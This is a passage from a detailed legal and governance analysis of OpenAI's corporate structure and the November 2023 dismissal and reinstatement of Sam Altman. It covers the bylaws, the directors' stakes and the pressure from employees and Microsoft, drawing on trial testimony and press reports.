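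A tie between employees and outsiders cannot be the whole explanation, though, because from late March to mid-July four of the seven directors were outsiders, who could have elected someone without the employees' votes. Perhaps the outsiders disagreed among themselves, or nobody wanted to elect a director whom the chief executive opposed. Recruiting was also harder than in 2018, because many people who understood AI now worked for OpenAI's competitors or customers, or invested in them.

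The 2019 rules did not require OpenAI to fill the vacant board seats. The stake limit capped the proportion of directors who could hold stakes, but it did not set a minimum board size.

### From a partnership to limited liability companies

In January 2023, OpenAI LP became OpenAI OpCo, LLC, according to a court disclosure quoted in *OpenAI corporate structure*, a sourced chart by Domdomegg on Wikimedia Commons. A limited liability company (LLC) has no general or limited partners. Its owners, called "members", can leave the management to a "manager". OpenAI GP, previously the general partner, became the LLC's manager.

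Investors and employees held their interests in a series of companies above the operating business. The table shows how money moved up through these companies. It relies mainly on a November 2025 disclosure, so some of the links may have been different in early 2023.

| Company | Position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | The operating business, formerly OpenAI LP |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Owns OpenAI OpCo; Microsoft's interest is here |
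| OAI Corporation | Part-owner of OpenAI Global |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns OAI Corporation; its own owners include Aestas, LLC and various individuals |
| Aestas, LLC | Part-owner of OpenAI Holdings |
| Aestas Management Company, LLC | Owns Aestas, LLC; employees and former employees hold units here |

In late 2022, OpenAI prepared a map of its structure, which Fortune reviewed. The map showed that the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees, Microsoft and venture capital firms. The nonprofit's power still came through OpenAI GP, and the extra companies did not weaken it.

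The change made little practical difference to the board, but it left the 2019 rules with outdated wording. They referred to "stakes in the partnership" and the interests of "limited partners", and the business no longer had either. A director who wanted to vote on a payout could have argued that the rules had lapsed, but the argument would have been weak because the purpose of the rules was obvious and OpenAI still described its independent directors as having no equity. A careful board would still have rewritten the rules, but there is no public sign that OpenAI did.

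### What Altman signed

On 10 April 2023 OpenAI GP adopted a new company agreement for Aestas. Altman, as chief executive of OpenAI GP, signed for every party to the contract, once for the manager and twice for the owners. He could sign for the owners because OpenAI GP was also their attorney-in-fact, with authority to sign on their behalf. Investment funds often use this arrangement to avoid collecting hundreds of signatures.

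The agreement gives the company and its manager broad power over employees' equity. By default, a quarter of an employee's units vest, or become theirs, after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. An employee with 480 units would have 120 after a year and 10 more each month. If they left after 18 months, they would have 180 vested units and could lose the other 300. The company could then require them to withdraw, and it would cancel the 180 as well if they did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days.

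Owners needed the company's consent to transfer vested units. They usually got cash for them through a tender offer, in which outsiders buy units from many employees at once. The manager decided when to hold a tender offer, who could take part, how many units they could sell, and at what price.

The voting exclusion was meant for decisions much like a tender offer, which gives cash to unit holders, possibly including directors. But the cash comes from outside buyers rather than the company, so someone could argue that it is not a "payout". More basically, the exclusion restricted how directors voted, and if Altman approved a tender offer as chief executive of OpenAI GP, there might be no vote to restrict. It is unknown whether he took these decisions to the board.

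The same agreement weakens one argument for the narrow reading of the stake limit. It has detailed terms for relatives and other "family affiliates" who hold units, and for people with an indirect interest in an owner's units. OpenAI was therefore already tracking some of its employees' indirect holdings, and could have asked its directors about theirs with little extra work.

Altman had a post at every level of the structure. OpenAI's tax return for 2022 lists him as a director, president and chief executive of the nonprofit. He was also chief executive of OpenAI GP and ran the operating business. The directors had the final say, because they could overrule or replace him at any time. Unless they did, he exercised the nonprofit's powers day to day and largely decided what the directors heard about.

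The board was not told about some important things. Zilis testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 without telling it. After GPT-4's release in 2023, Toner learned that Microsoft had put out a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed risky models. "I was used to the board not being informed about things," she testified. Both women were critical of Altman by then, and Musk's side used their testimony, but they described the same problem independently.

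McCauley, who joined the board in November 2018, said she had been "cautiously optimistic" at first because the structure was designed to resist pressure from investors. The 2019 rules addressed that pressure, but the structure also depended on management to keep the directors informed, and the rules did nothing to ensure this. Even a director with no stake and a full vote could not vote on a product launch if nobody had told the board about it.

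## November 2023: how four directors could dismiss the chief executive

By the autumn of 2023, four of the six directors no longer trusted Altman to keep the board informed. On Thursday 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended his employment and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, according to Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told him on a video call the next day. They also removed Brockman from the board, which he chaired. Musk's complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon (2024), notes that they let him keep his job at the company, but he resigned the same day.

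The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had neither a board seat nor a vote. The directors did not need permission from Microsoft or any other investor to dismiss him (Fortune, 2023).

### The route under the 2016 bylaws

The trial coverage does not show which powers the four directors used. The 2016 bylaws suggest one route in particular, if OpenAI had not changed the relevant articles by 2023. This is an inference from the bylaws, and no court has ruled on it.

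The four directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman at a board meeting, but the bylaws required 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman and Brockman. Brockman wrote on X that he had not known about the meeting. By his account, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to arrange a talk at noon on Friday, well under 48 hours later. A director who attends a meeting without objecting to it waives notice, so Altman may have done so by joining the call. Brockman did not waive notice, because he was not on the call.

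The board could also decide on paper, but only if all six directors signed. Altman would have had to sign his own dismissal.

The directors had much more freedom when they acted as the corporation's members, because four of the six could then remove the other two in writing and without warning. The full procedure would have been:

1. D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner sign a consent as members, removing Altman and Brockman as directors, and deliver it to the corporation.
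2. Altman and Brockman immediately stop being members too, which leaves a board of four.
3. The same four sign a second consent, this time as the board, dismissing Altman as president and chief executive and appointing Murati.
4. Acting for the nonprofit, which owns OpenAI GP, they replace him as chief executive of OpenAI GP and, through it, at the operating business.

They could have done all this in an evening without meeting, because the bylaws let each member sign a separate copy. They could also sign electronically, but they could email the members' consent to the company's secretary only if the board had already passed a resolution allowing it.

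Removing Brockman as chair took no separate step, because he could not chair a board he no longer sat on. The bylaws did not protect the title either, since they do not mention a chair and have the president preside at board meetings.

### What the directors signed, and when

The document that Field describes matches the third step. Only four people signed it, so either Altman and Brockman had already lost their board seats or the document had no effect. Field doesn't mention a separate document removing them as directors. The four may have signed one that the press has not described, or put both decisions in a single document.

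Sources disagree on the date of the vote. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also dates it to 16 November. But according to Fortune (2024), the board dismissed Altman in a virtual meeting on 17 November, and Fortune reported that the directors removed Brockman shortly after firing Altman. If Brockman was still a director on the night of 16 November, the board needed his signature and didn't have it. Most likely, both reports follow the order in which the two men heard the news, which may differ from the order in which the directors signed.

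The directors may also have got the formalities wrong. According to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Brockman testified that when several directors had wanted to remove Zilis, "We actually had a board vote". Under the 2016 bylaws, only the members could remove a director. Brockman was probably speaking loosely, since the same people were both members and directors, but people who don't distinguish the roles in conversation may not distinguish them on paper either. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

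On Friday, the four directors could easily have fixed a mistake by signing again, but that was no longer possible by Monday because Sutskever had joined the employees' petition to bring Altman back. If Altman and Brockman had still legally been directors, the three outside directors would have been only half of a six-member board, short of a majority. A challenger could also have cited the odd clause in the 2015 certificate that said OpenAI had no members. Nobody is known to have tested either argument in court, and Altman's return within days removed the main reason to try.

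### Why the directors gave no warning

Altman could have used the same power to remove any of the three outside directors without notice if Brockman, Sutskever and one other director had signed with him.

Altman had already tried to persuade one of the four directors, D'Angelo, to leave. In April 2023 he emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, according to deposition testimony quoted by Heath in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Toner testified that the directors had recently discussed such conflicts in detail and agreed that a director could not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced language models. D'Angelo was within this rule because Quora's chat service, Poe, used models made by others. Brockman then gave a different reason, which was that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director made communication difficult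 inside OpenAI. At the trial, Brockman said he had supported removing D'Angelo or at least having him partly recuse himself.

Toner's place on the board came into question next. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman told her he was concerned about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave. Brockman also supported removing her.

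McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed she said Toner should obviously leave the board. If she had held that view, she, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have provided the four signatures needed to remove Toner the same day.

The board had six directors, so the four who wanted to dismiss Altman also had no votes to spare. A properly called meeting would have given him two days to win one of them back. According to The Verge, Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that "as soon as Sam had any inkling" of their plans he would do everything he could to undermine the board. Sutskever had the same fear. He sent his evidence only to the three outsiders, using a form of disappearing email, because he thought Altman would otherwise "find a way to make" the discussions "disappear".

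The risk of a leak is a good explanation for why the directors surprised Altman, but a weaker excuse for not checking the evidence. Sutskever's memo named several employees whom the directors might want to interview, but he could not recall discussing this with the directors. Interviews would have made a leak more likely, but the directors were about to dismiss a chief executive based largely on one colleague's file.

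### Whether the voting exclusion applied

The 2019 voting exclusion barred directors with stakes from decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Sutskever had a stake of about $4 billion, judging by figures that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave in a text exchange with Altman and Nadella during the crisis. Lightcap estimated that buying out employees' equity would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's vested shares and $29 billion with them. Heath thinks Sutskever may have been the largest individual shareholder. If the exclusion covered the dismissal, Sutskever had no right to cast the fourth vote for it.

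The rule on conflicts between the mission and financial returns probably did not apply to the dismissal. The directors complained that Altman had misled them, and investors also benefit from an honest chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner told the Wall Street Journal the decision was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. On that account, the board was not choosing between the mission and anyone's returns.

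The opposing argument relies on the words "may conflict", which require only a possible conflict. Replacing the head of a company can cost its investors a great deal, and the nonprofit's directors were free to ignore that cost. Sutskever recalled that after the dismissal the executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Destroying the company would clearly conflict with investors' interests. But Toner was then discussing whether to reverse the decision, so her remark is better evidence that the exclusion covered Altman's return than that it covered his removal.

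The table shows how a vote to dismiss Altman would have gone under each reading, assuming he and Brockman voted against it whenever they could.

| Reading of the exclusion | Directors who could vote | Likely vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It did not apply | All six | 4 to 2 | Dismissed |
| It applied, and only units that a director owned personally counted as a stake | Altman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 to 1 | Dismissed |
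| It applied, and indirect stakes counted too | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3 to 0 | Dismissed |

The exclusion could have saved Altman only if all six directors attended and the bylaws still required a majority of those present, since three votes would then have been too few. But Sutskever wanted the motion to pass and could have left the room, so that three votes would have been a majority of the five directors remaining.

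In theory, the exclusion would have made Altman easier to remove. The bylaws require as many signatures as the votes needed at a meeting of everyone "having a right to vote thereon". If Brockman and Sutskever had lost that right, only four members would have counted, and three signatures would have been a majority. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could then have removed Altman and Brockman from the board without Sutskever. If Altman's indirect stake had disqualified him too, any two of those three outside directors could have removed them.

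They would then have needed a meeting to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Sutskever would still have been one of four directors, so the board could not have acted in writing without his signature, and the exclusion would have barred him from signing. But he could have waived his right to notice of the meeting and let the other three vote.

Oddly, under the narrow reading, Sutskever, who had collected the evidence, would have lost his vote because he owned units, while Altman would have kept a vote on his own dismissal because he owned none. A sensible conflict-of-interest policy would have excluded Altman as a matter of ordinary good practice, but neither of the 2019 rules required a director to stay out of a decision about their own job, and the bylaws' article on interested directors covered contracts.

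Nobody is known to have raised the exclusion in November 2023. Sutskever's stake came up in his October 2025 deposition, when Musk's lawyer asked whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had worried about losing his equity. He said he had not. The lawyer later argued that the questions about his stake were relevant to his possible bias, but did not suggest that his vote was invalid.

### The 2019 design, the bylaws and the empty seats

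The partnership's design gave investors no vote on the dismissal. An August 2018 term sheet for prospective investors, described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, stated that the directors' fiduciary duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners", so investors had agreed in advance that the board owed them no duty when it decided. Because the nonprofit controlled the partnership through OpenAI GP, the directors of a small charity could remove the head of the business that made ChatGPT as well as the charity's own president.

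The limit on directors' stakes contributed less to the dismissal. It ensured that most directors had no stake, and on OpenAI's reading four of the six had none, but one of those four was Altman. He was dismissed by the other three and Sutskever, who had a stake of about $4 billion. The limit may have helped indirectly by discouraging OpenAI from giving units to the three outside directors, who might have been more hesitant with millions of dollars at risk. However, Sutskever had far more at risk and still took part.

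The power to dismiss the chief executive came from the 2016 bylaws, which predate the partnership. OpenAI could have dismissed its president the same way when it was a research charity with no investors, and many American charities could dismiss theirs this way today.

The empty seats made the dismissal harder in numerical terms, although people usually say they made it easier. The table shows how many signatures a removal needed as the board shrank during 2023, and how many directors other than Altman and Brockman could have refused to sign without blocking it.

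| Directors in office | Signatures needed | Directors other than Altman and Brockman | Refusals the group could afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 8, after Hoffman left | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 7, after Zilis left | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6, after Hurd left | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, a period Bloomberg also reports, but that it had not been feasible. He was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and this happened when several directors left in quick succession. Among those who left were Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, who had been on good terms with Altman. Altman had pressed Hoffman to leave, so he may have helped remove a director who would have protected him.

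Filling the vacant seats could have made Altman's removal easier or prevented it. In 2023 the directors considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said that Altman generally preferred people with a background in commercial startups, and that he contributed significantly to the deadlock. One more director who shared the outsiders' concerns would have made Sutskever's signature unnecessary. Adding one ally of Altman's would not have saved him, because four signatures are still a majority of seven, but adding two would have raised the requirement to five.

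### What the directors held against Altman

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, Adi Robertson reported in Field and Lopatto's live coverage. She described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single decisive act. Local News Matters reported that her grounds included a lack of "honesty and candor" and "resistance to board oversight".

The outsiders, probably through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also wrote a second memo, about Brockman, which has not become public. In 2025, in answer to a lawyer's question, he said he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

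McCauley confirmed six incidents in her deposition, though she was answering yes or no to a lawyer's list. One was the false report of her own opinion of Toner. Another was Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board. The other four concerned information about products:

- **ChatGPT.** Altman did not tell the board about the release beforehand.
- **The test in India.** He did not disclose that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 there without approval from the joint safety panel, the Deployment Safety Board.
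- **Changes to GPT-4.** In winter 2022 he told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- **GPT-4 Turbo.** In 2023 he claimed that OpenAI's legal department had decided this model did not need the panel's review.

The directors worked part-time and had no laboratory of their own, so they depended on that panel to know whether someone had checked a model. Inaccurately telling them that the panel had approved something was therefore worse than telling them nothing, because it gave them a reason to stop asking about it.

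Murati testified under oath that the claim about the legal department was false, according to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Sutskever made the same accusation in his memo, but he doesn't count as a second source because he had taken the information and the screenshots from Murati. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose opinion was in question. He admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". McCauley had also relied on screenshots. The directors' case about GPT-4 Turbo therefore rested mainly on Murati. The complaint about ChatGPT is much stronger because Zilis made it independently.

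Toner's examples of resistance to oversight concerned the board itself. After Altman tried to remove D'Angelo, she persuaded Altman to raise the supposed communication problems with D'Angelo first. She later found out that Altman had instead complained only that D'Angelo's product, Poe, used models from Anthropic, a competitor. D'Angelo had become more active as a director after seeing GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, and she concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove him. They could fairly have objected to a director whose product competed with ChatGPT, but the fact that they gave the board two different reasons supports her conclusion.

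Toner also testified that Altman wanted to contribute several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. She, D'Angelo and McCauley told Altman it was inappropriate, and he did not go ahead. The 2019 rules would not have prevented the contribution. Hurd could have accepted the money, rejoined the board and still counted as a director without a stake.

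The undisclosed ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund also troubled Toner. She said Altman sat on the board as "a supposedly independent board director", and she understood him to have a financial stake in the fund. The directors could hardly judge his independence without knowing what he owned. Altman denies that he ever profited from the fund.

Murati's complaints were narrower. She called them "completely management related" and said Altman had undermined her ability to do her job. She had criticized him in writing, apparently to him directly, as early as September 2022. She also testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" when it fired him. Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced them.

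### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified in May 2026 that the board had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). He defended himself at the trial as honest and trustworthy (Fortune, 2026). His complaint about the procedure is fair, because the directors gave him no list of incidents and no chance to explain them, and their public statement was too vague for anyone else to judge. But the complaint is not a rebuttal of McCauley's list, and the bylaws did not entitle him to a hearing.

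After Altman returned, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

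This seems to contradict McCauley, since three of her six incidents involved safety reviews. The two accounts are consistent if the directors objected to what Altman told them about the reviews and not to the models themselves. Toner had drawn the same distinction in December 2023, and it also supports the view that the voting exclusion did not apply.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is only a limited criticism of the board, because the directors could dismiss an officer without cause and did not have to show that his conduct required it. The firm's more serious criticism was that they had acted on a short timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. The published summary does not specify which documents the directors signed or in what capacity, so it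 supports their general authority but does not confirm how they exercised it.

Zilis objected at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Fortune noted in 2024 that OpenAI had not explained where the loss of trust came from. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed Taylor as a director before the dismissal. By her recollection, Taylor mentioned his many connections to Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him for a board seat. These are good reasons for caution about the findings that favored Altman. They matter less for the finding that the old board had acted within its powers, because that finding did not help Altman, whom the new directors had decided to keep as chief executive.

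## The five days after: why legal control did not hold

After the four directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board, they were its only members. No investor, executive or employee could vote them out or overturn Altman's dismissal, but the directors reversed it themselves within five days.

| November 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 | The board announces the dismissal, and Brockman resigns. |
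| Saturday 18 | Investors and employees press the board to take Altman back. Two directors call him about returning. |
| Sunday 19 | The board replaces Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. |
| Monday 20 | Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threaten to follow them, and Sutskever joins the employees. |
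| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. |

Altman described the Saturday call in a March 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He said that two directors, whom he did not name, told him "we didn't mean to destabilize things" and asked to discuss his return. He set conditions, and people kept telling him over the weekend that a deal was close, but the board then appointed Shear.

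If Altman's account is right, some directors were having doubts within a day, but the board as a whole was still prepared to go on without him on Sunday night. Murati, the board's first choice to replace him, had pushed to rehire him and Brockman in different roles, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Confino (2023) in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

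### The employees' letter and Microsoft's offer

On Monday nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed an open letter to the board, according to Fan and Nguyen. Late that evening Confino put the figure at more than 700 of roughly 750. By both counts, more than nine in ten had signed, including Murati, Lightcap and Kwon.

The employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, who had left the board in July. They told the directors that the board "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI".

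By Confino's figures, about 50 people would have stayed. The board would still have controlled the company and its contracts, but hardly anyone would have been left to do the research or keep ChatGPT running.

An AI researcher can easily find another job, but it is hard for 700 people to move together. Microsoft removed that obstacle by assuring the employees that it had positions for all of them, and Nadella said publicly that Microsoft wanted anyone who was leaving. A Microsoft executive said they could have the same compensation, according to a press report cited by Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group. That might have been extremely expensive, since Lightcap estimated that buying out the employees' equity would cost up to $29 billion, but Microsoft never had to pay it.

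Toner testified in 2026 that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, California Insider reports. She said it "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat to leave and gave Altman more leverage. Her testimony fits the order of events, since the board held out through a weekend of pressure from investors and executives, then settled the day after the offer and the letter.

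### Microsoft's computers

Microsoft also supplied the computing that OpenAI needed to train and run its models. Confino called the power to withhold it an even bigger trump card than withdrawing money. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off computing, and Nadella said during the crisis that he planned to stay in business with OpenAI.

Fan and Nguyen explain that a significant part of Microsoft's investment took the form of cloud computing purchases instead of cash. They cite a Semafor report, published the day after the dismissal, that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion Microsoft committed in 2023. If the board fell out with Microsoft, it therefore risked OpenAI's future support as well as its current supply of computing.

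But Microsoft needed OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. He called the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. In principle that gave the directors some bargaining power, but Microsoft could have removed most of it by hiring OpenAI's staff, because it already had the computers and rights to some of OpenAI's technology. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, told Confino that the board had practically handed over its intellectual property.

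### The planned share sale

OpenAI's employees were also about to receive a large amount of money. The venture fund Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for their units that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The law firm Foley & Lardner wrote that the dismissal disrupted the sale and that Altman's reinstatement allowed it to proceed.

The sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but it is hard to tell how many signed because of it, since people who signed out of loyalty to him or because everyone nearby was signing would have acted the same way. Rose Chan Loui, the nonprofit law specialist, thought the explanation was straightforward. "They all have an interest in the for-profit", she said in *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*. The employees themselves wrote that the board had undermined the mission.

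Carrying out the threat to move to Microsoft would have been a poor way to save the sale. Employees who left would have lost their unvested units, and those who stayed would have owned part of a company with few employees left. For anyone who cared mainly about money, the threat made sense only if they expected the board to give in or Microsoft to make up the loss.

### Stakes outside the boardroom

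The 2019 rules applied only to directors and did not limit how many employees could hold units. By 2023 most of the staff held stakes, and they could resign even though they had no votes.

The nonprofit had almost no staff of its own to oppose them. Chan Loui pointed out that its original employees had moved to the for-profit company, so few people were left to stand up for the nonprofit.

The directors without stakes kept their majority throughout. Of the four remaining directors, only Sutskever is known to have held units. Under the 2016 bylaws, a decision at a meeting of all four needed three votes, so Altman could not return unless at least two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner agreed. After Sutskever changed sides, those three could also have removed him from the board with their three signatures, but they did not.

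There was a stronger case for applying the voting exclusion here than to the dismissal. By Monday the directors were weighing the company's survival, and with it the investors' returns, against their own view of what the mission required. On that reading, Sutskever should have abstained. According to a Reuters report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd, he voted to reinstate Altman, and nobody is known to have objected. His abstention would not have changed much, because it would have left the decision to the three outside directors. They gave way to pressure from people who had no vote and were not outvoted by anyone with a stake.

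### Sutskever's change of side

Sutskever had collected the evidence against Altman. On Monday morning, three days after the dismissal, he wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it, and Fortune (2023) reported that he was threatening to quit. He also signed the employees' letter, which demanded that he resign as a director.

His stake, then about $4 billion, was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to Reuters (2026). It gave him a possible motive for changing his mind, but he denied in his deposition that he had worried about losing his equity, and at the trial he said he had signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction, as Fortune reports.

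The timing does not show whether Sutskever changed his position to protect his units or OpenAI's research. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He could therefore have supported the dismissal on Friday, thinking that whichever he cared about was safe, and turned against it on Monday when it was not.

His denial is weak evidence, because he still held the stake when he testified and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But no public evidence shows that money changed his mind, and other parts of his testimony fit the explanation that he was worried about the company itself. When asked about Toner's remark that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, he said he could imagine that being true in extreme circumstances, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

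### What else the directors could have done

According to Sutskever, on the Saturday or Sunday the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or the reverse. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited about the idea, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

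The voting exclusion would very likely have applied to a merger like this. In that case, Sutskever could have argued against the merger but not voted on it. The three outside directors could have approved it over his objection, but they could not have forced Anthropic to agree or OpenAI's researchers to work for the merged company.

The board's other option was to keep Shear and let people leave. Foley & Lardner doubted that the law allowed directors to serve "all of humanity" while ignoring the subsidiary's investors and employees altogether. That doubt seems overstated for the investors, who had accepted in writing that the mission came first.

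The more serious problem for the directors was that losing the employees would harm the nonprofit's own interests. Its main asset was its position in the company, including a right to profits above the caps. If the employees moved to Microsoft, they would carry on developing the technology at a business that the nonprofit did not control and that did not share its mission. The directors would find that much harder to defend than closing a dangerous laboratory, which could serve the mission, particularly when the complaint against Altman was about honesty, not an immediate danger.

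### The settlement

On the evening of 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle". Altman would return as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither would get a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, while D'Angelo would stay. Taylor would become chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would take the third seat.

The employees had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman said he was grateful for that, though he did not think he could have worked with the old board in the same configuration. He said the old directors had suggested Summers but not Taylor. He said of choosing directors that "you do that on the battlefield", without time for a rigorous selection.

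Microsoft took part in choosing the directors, although it had no right to. GeekWire reports that Altman discussed candidates by text on 21 November with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Smith thought Summers was "too risky a proposition". Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Courthouse News places these messages after the reinstatement, but Altman was still negotiating his return when he wrote them, so GeekWire's date is almost certainly right.

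Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The board did have that legal right, and Summers joined despite Smith's objection. But Altman, while negotiating his own return as chief executive, was seeking the approval of OpenAI's largest investor for the people who would supervise him. When asked why none of the people he suggested had a safety background, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem.

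None of this required changing the nonprofit's rules. OpenAI has not published the documents, but under the 2016 bylaws the four directors could have acted as members and elected Taylor and Summers by a written consent signed by three of them. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever could then have resigned. If they had resigned first, D'Angelo would have been the only member left and could have elected both newcomers alone.

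The nonprofit still owned OpenAI GP, which still managed the business. None of the three directors on the new board is known to have held units. If none did, it was the first board since 2019 on which no director had a stake, and on paper it complied with the stake limit better than the board it replaced. Microsoft received a nonvoting board observer.

### Whether the structure failed

In a letter of 9 January 2024, Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, urged California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit company now effectively controlled the nonprofit, and to seek the nonprofit's dissolution if it did. Weissman wrote that the two had fought after Altman's dismissal and that "the for-profit won". He cited Microsoft's offer, the employees' interest in the share sale, the observer seat and the departure of the directors who had voted against Altman.

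Weissman also quoted Toner's defence of the dismissal, posted on 29 November. She wrote that the dismissal was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", which was the directors' role and responsibility. He thought the directors had lost their seats for doing their job.

Toner's defence supports Weissman on that point but complicates his account of a contest between profit and mission. The directors did not dismiss Altman to stop a profitable product. Money became important afterward, when his absence threatened the share sale and the company's survival. The letter also describes the old directors as "themselves dismissed", although one stayed and the others resigned under an agreement. Weissman argues more convincingly that people with a financial interest in the company made the board's decision impossible to carry out.

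Fan and Nguyen reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the backlash came from fear of instability, not concern for safety, and that it in effect left the board unable to act independently. They blame the board's weak means of checking a dominant chief executive and its lack of clear accountability to outsiders. These criticisms call for different remedies. In November 2023 the most powerful outsiders wanted Altman back, so a board accountable to them would probably have reinstated him sooner.

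Foley & Lardner put more of the blame on how the directors carried out the dismissal. They published a short, vague statement on a slow Friday before a holiday week, told Microsoft about a minute before the public, and seemed to have no plan for the reaction. Without a fuller explanation, employees and investors came up with their own. Nadella, who called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city", testified that he never received a specific reason beyond the public statement. Toner gave her first extensive public account only in May 2024, when she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, according to Hetzner (2024).

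A fuller explanation might have kept some employees from signing the letter. But Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots in the case against Altman, and Sutskever, who had compiled them, both signed it despite knowing the evidence better than anyone else at the company. They were responding to a revolt that had already begun, so their signatures do not rule out that an honest explanation on Friday would have prevented it.

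Foley & Lardner also drew a more general lesson, that lawyers should not "confuse legal control with actual power". The events fit this well, since the directors' legal position was the same on Tuesday as on Friday. But a board's control is not always this weak, since boards fairly often dismiss chief executives without losing nearly all the staff. OpenAI's directors faced a business partner that had the computers, some rights to the technology and a job for every employee, just as the employees were about to sell their units. The directors might have done better after the sale, or with a successor who was committed to staying.

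Altman drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the board had too few limits on its power. In the March 2024 interview he said that most boards answer to shareholders, but that a nonprofit's directors have "quite a lot of power" unless it adopts other rules, and "don't really answer to anyone but themselves." He added that this was good in some ways, but that he would like OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole, as far as practical.

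His description of the law is accurate, but he was not a neutral critic. He had sat on that board for years, and people paid much less attention to its power while it supported him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that nonprofit boards answer to no one and called this "a fundamentally unsolved problem", because someone has to have the final say.

In practice, the directors had to answer to OpenAI's employees and Microsoft, who forced them to reverse a decision in five days in November 2023, faster than most shareholders could have. Neither the employees nor Microsoft represented the public that the nonprofit was supposed to benefit. The settlement did not change that, and the three directors who took over could choose their own successors, as the old board had.

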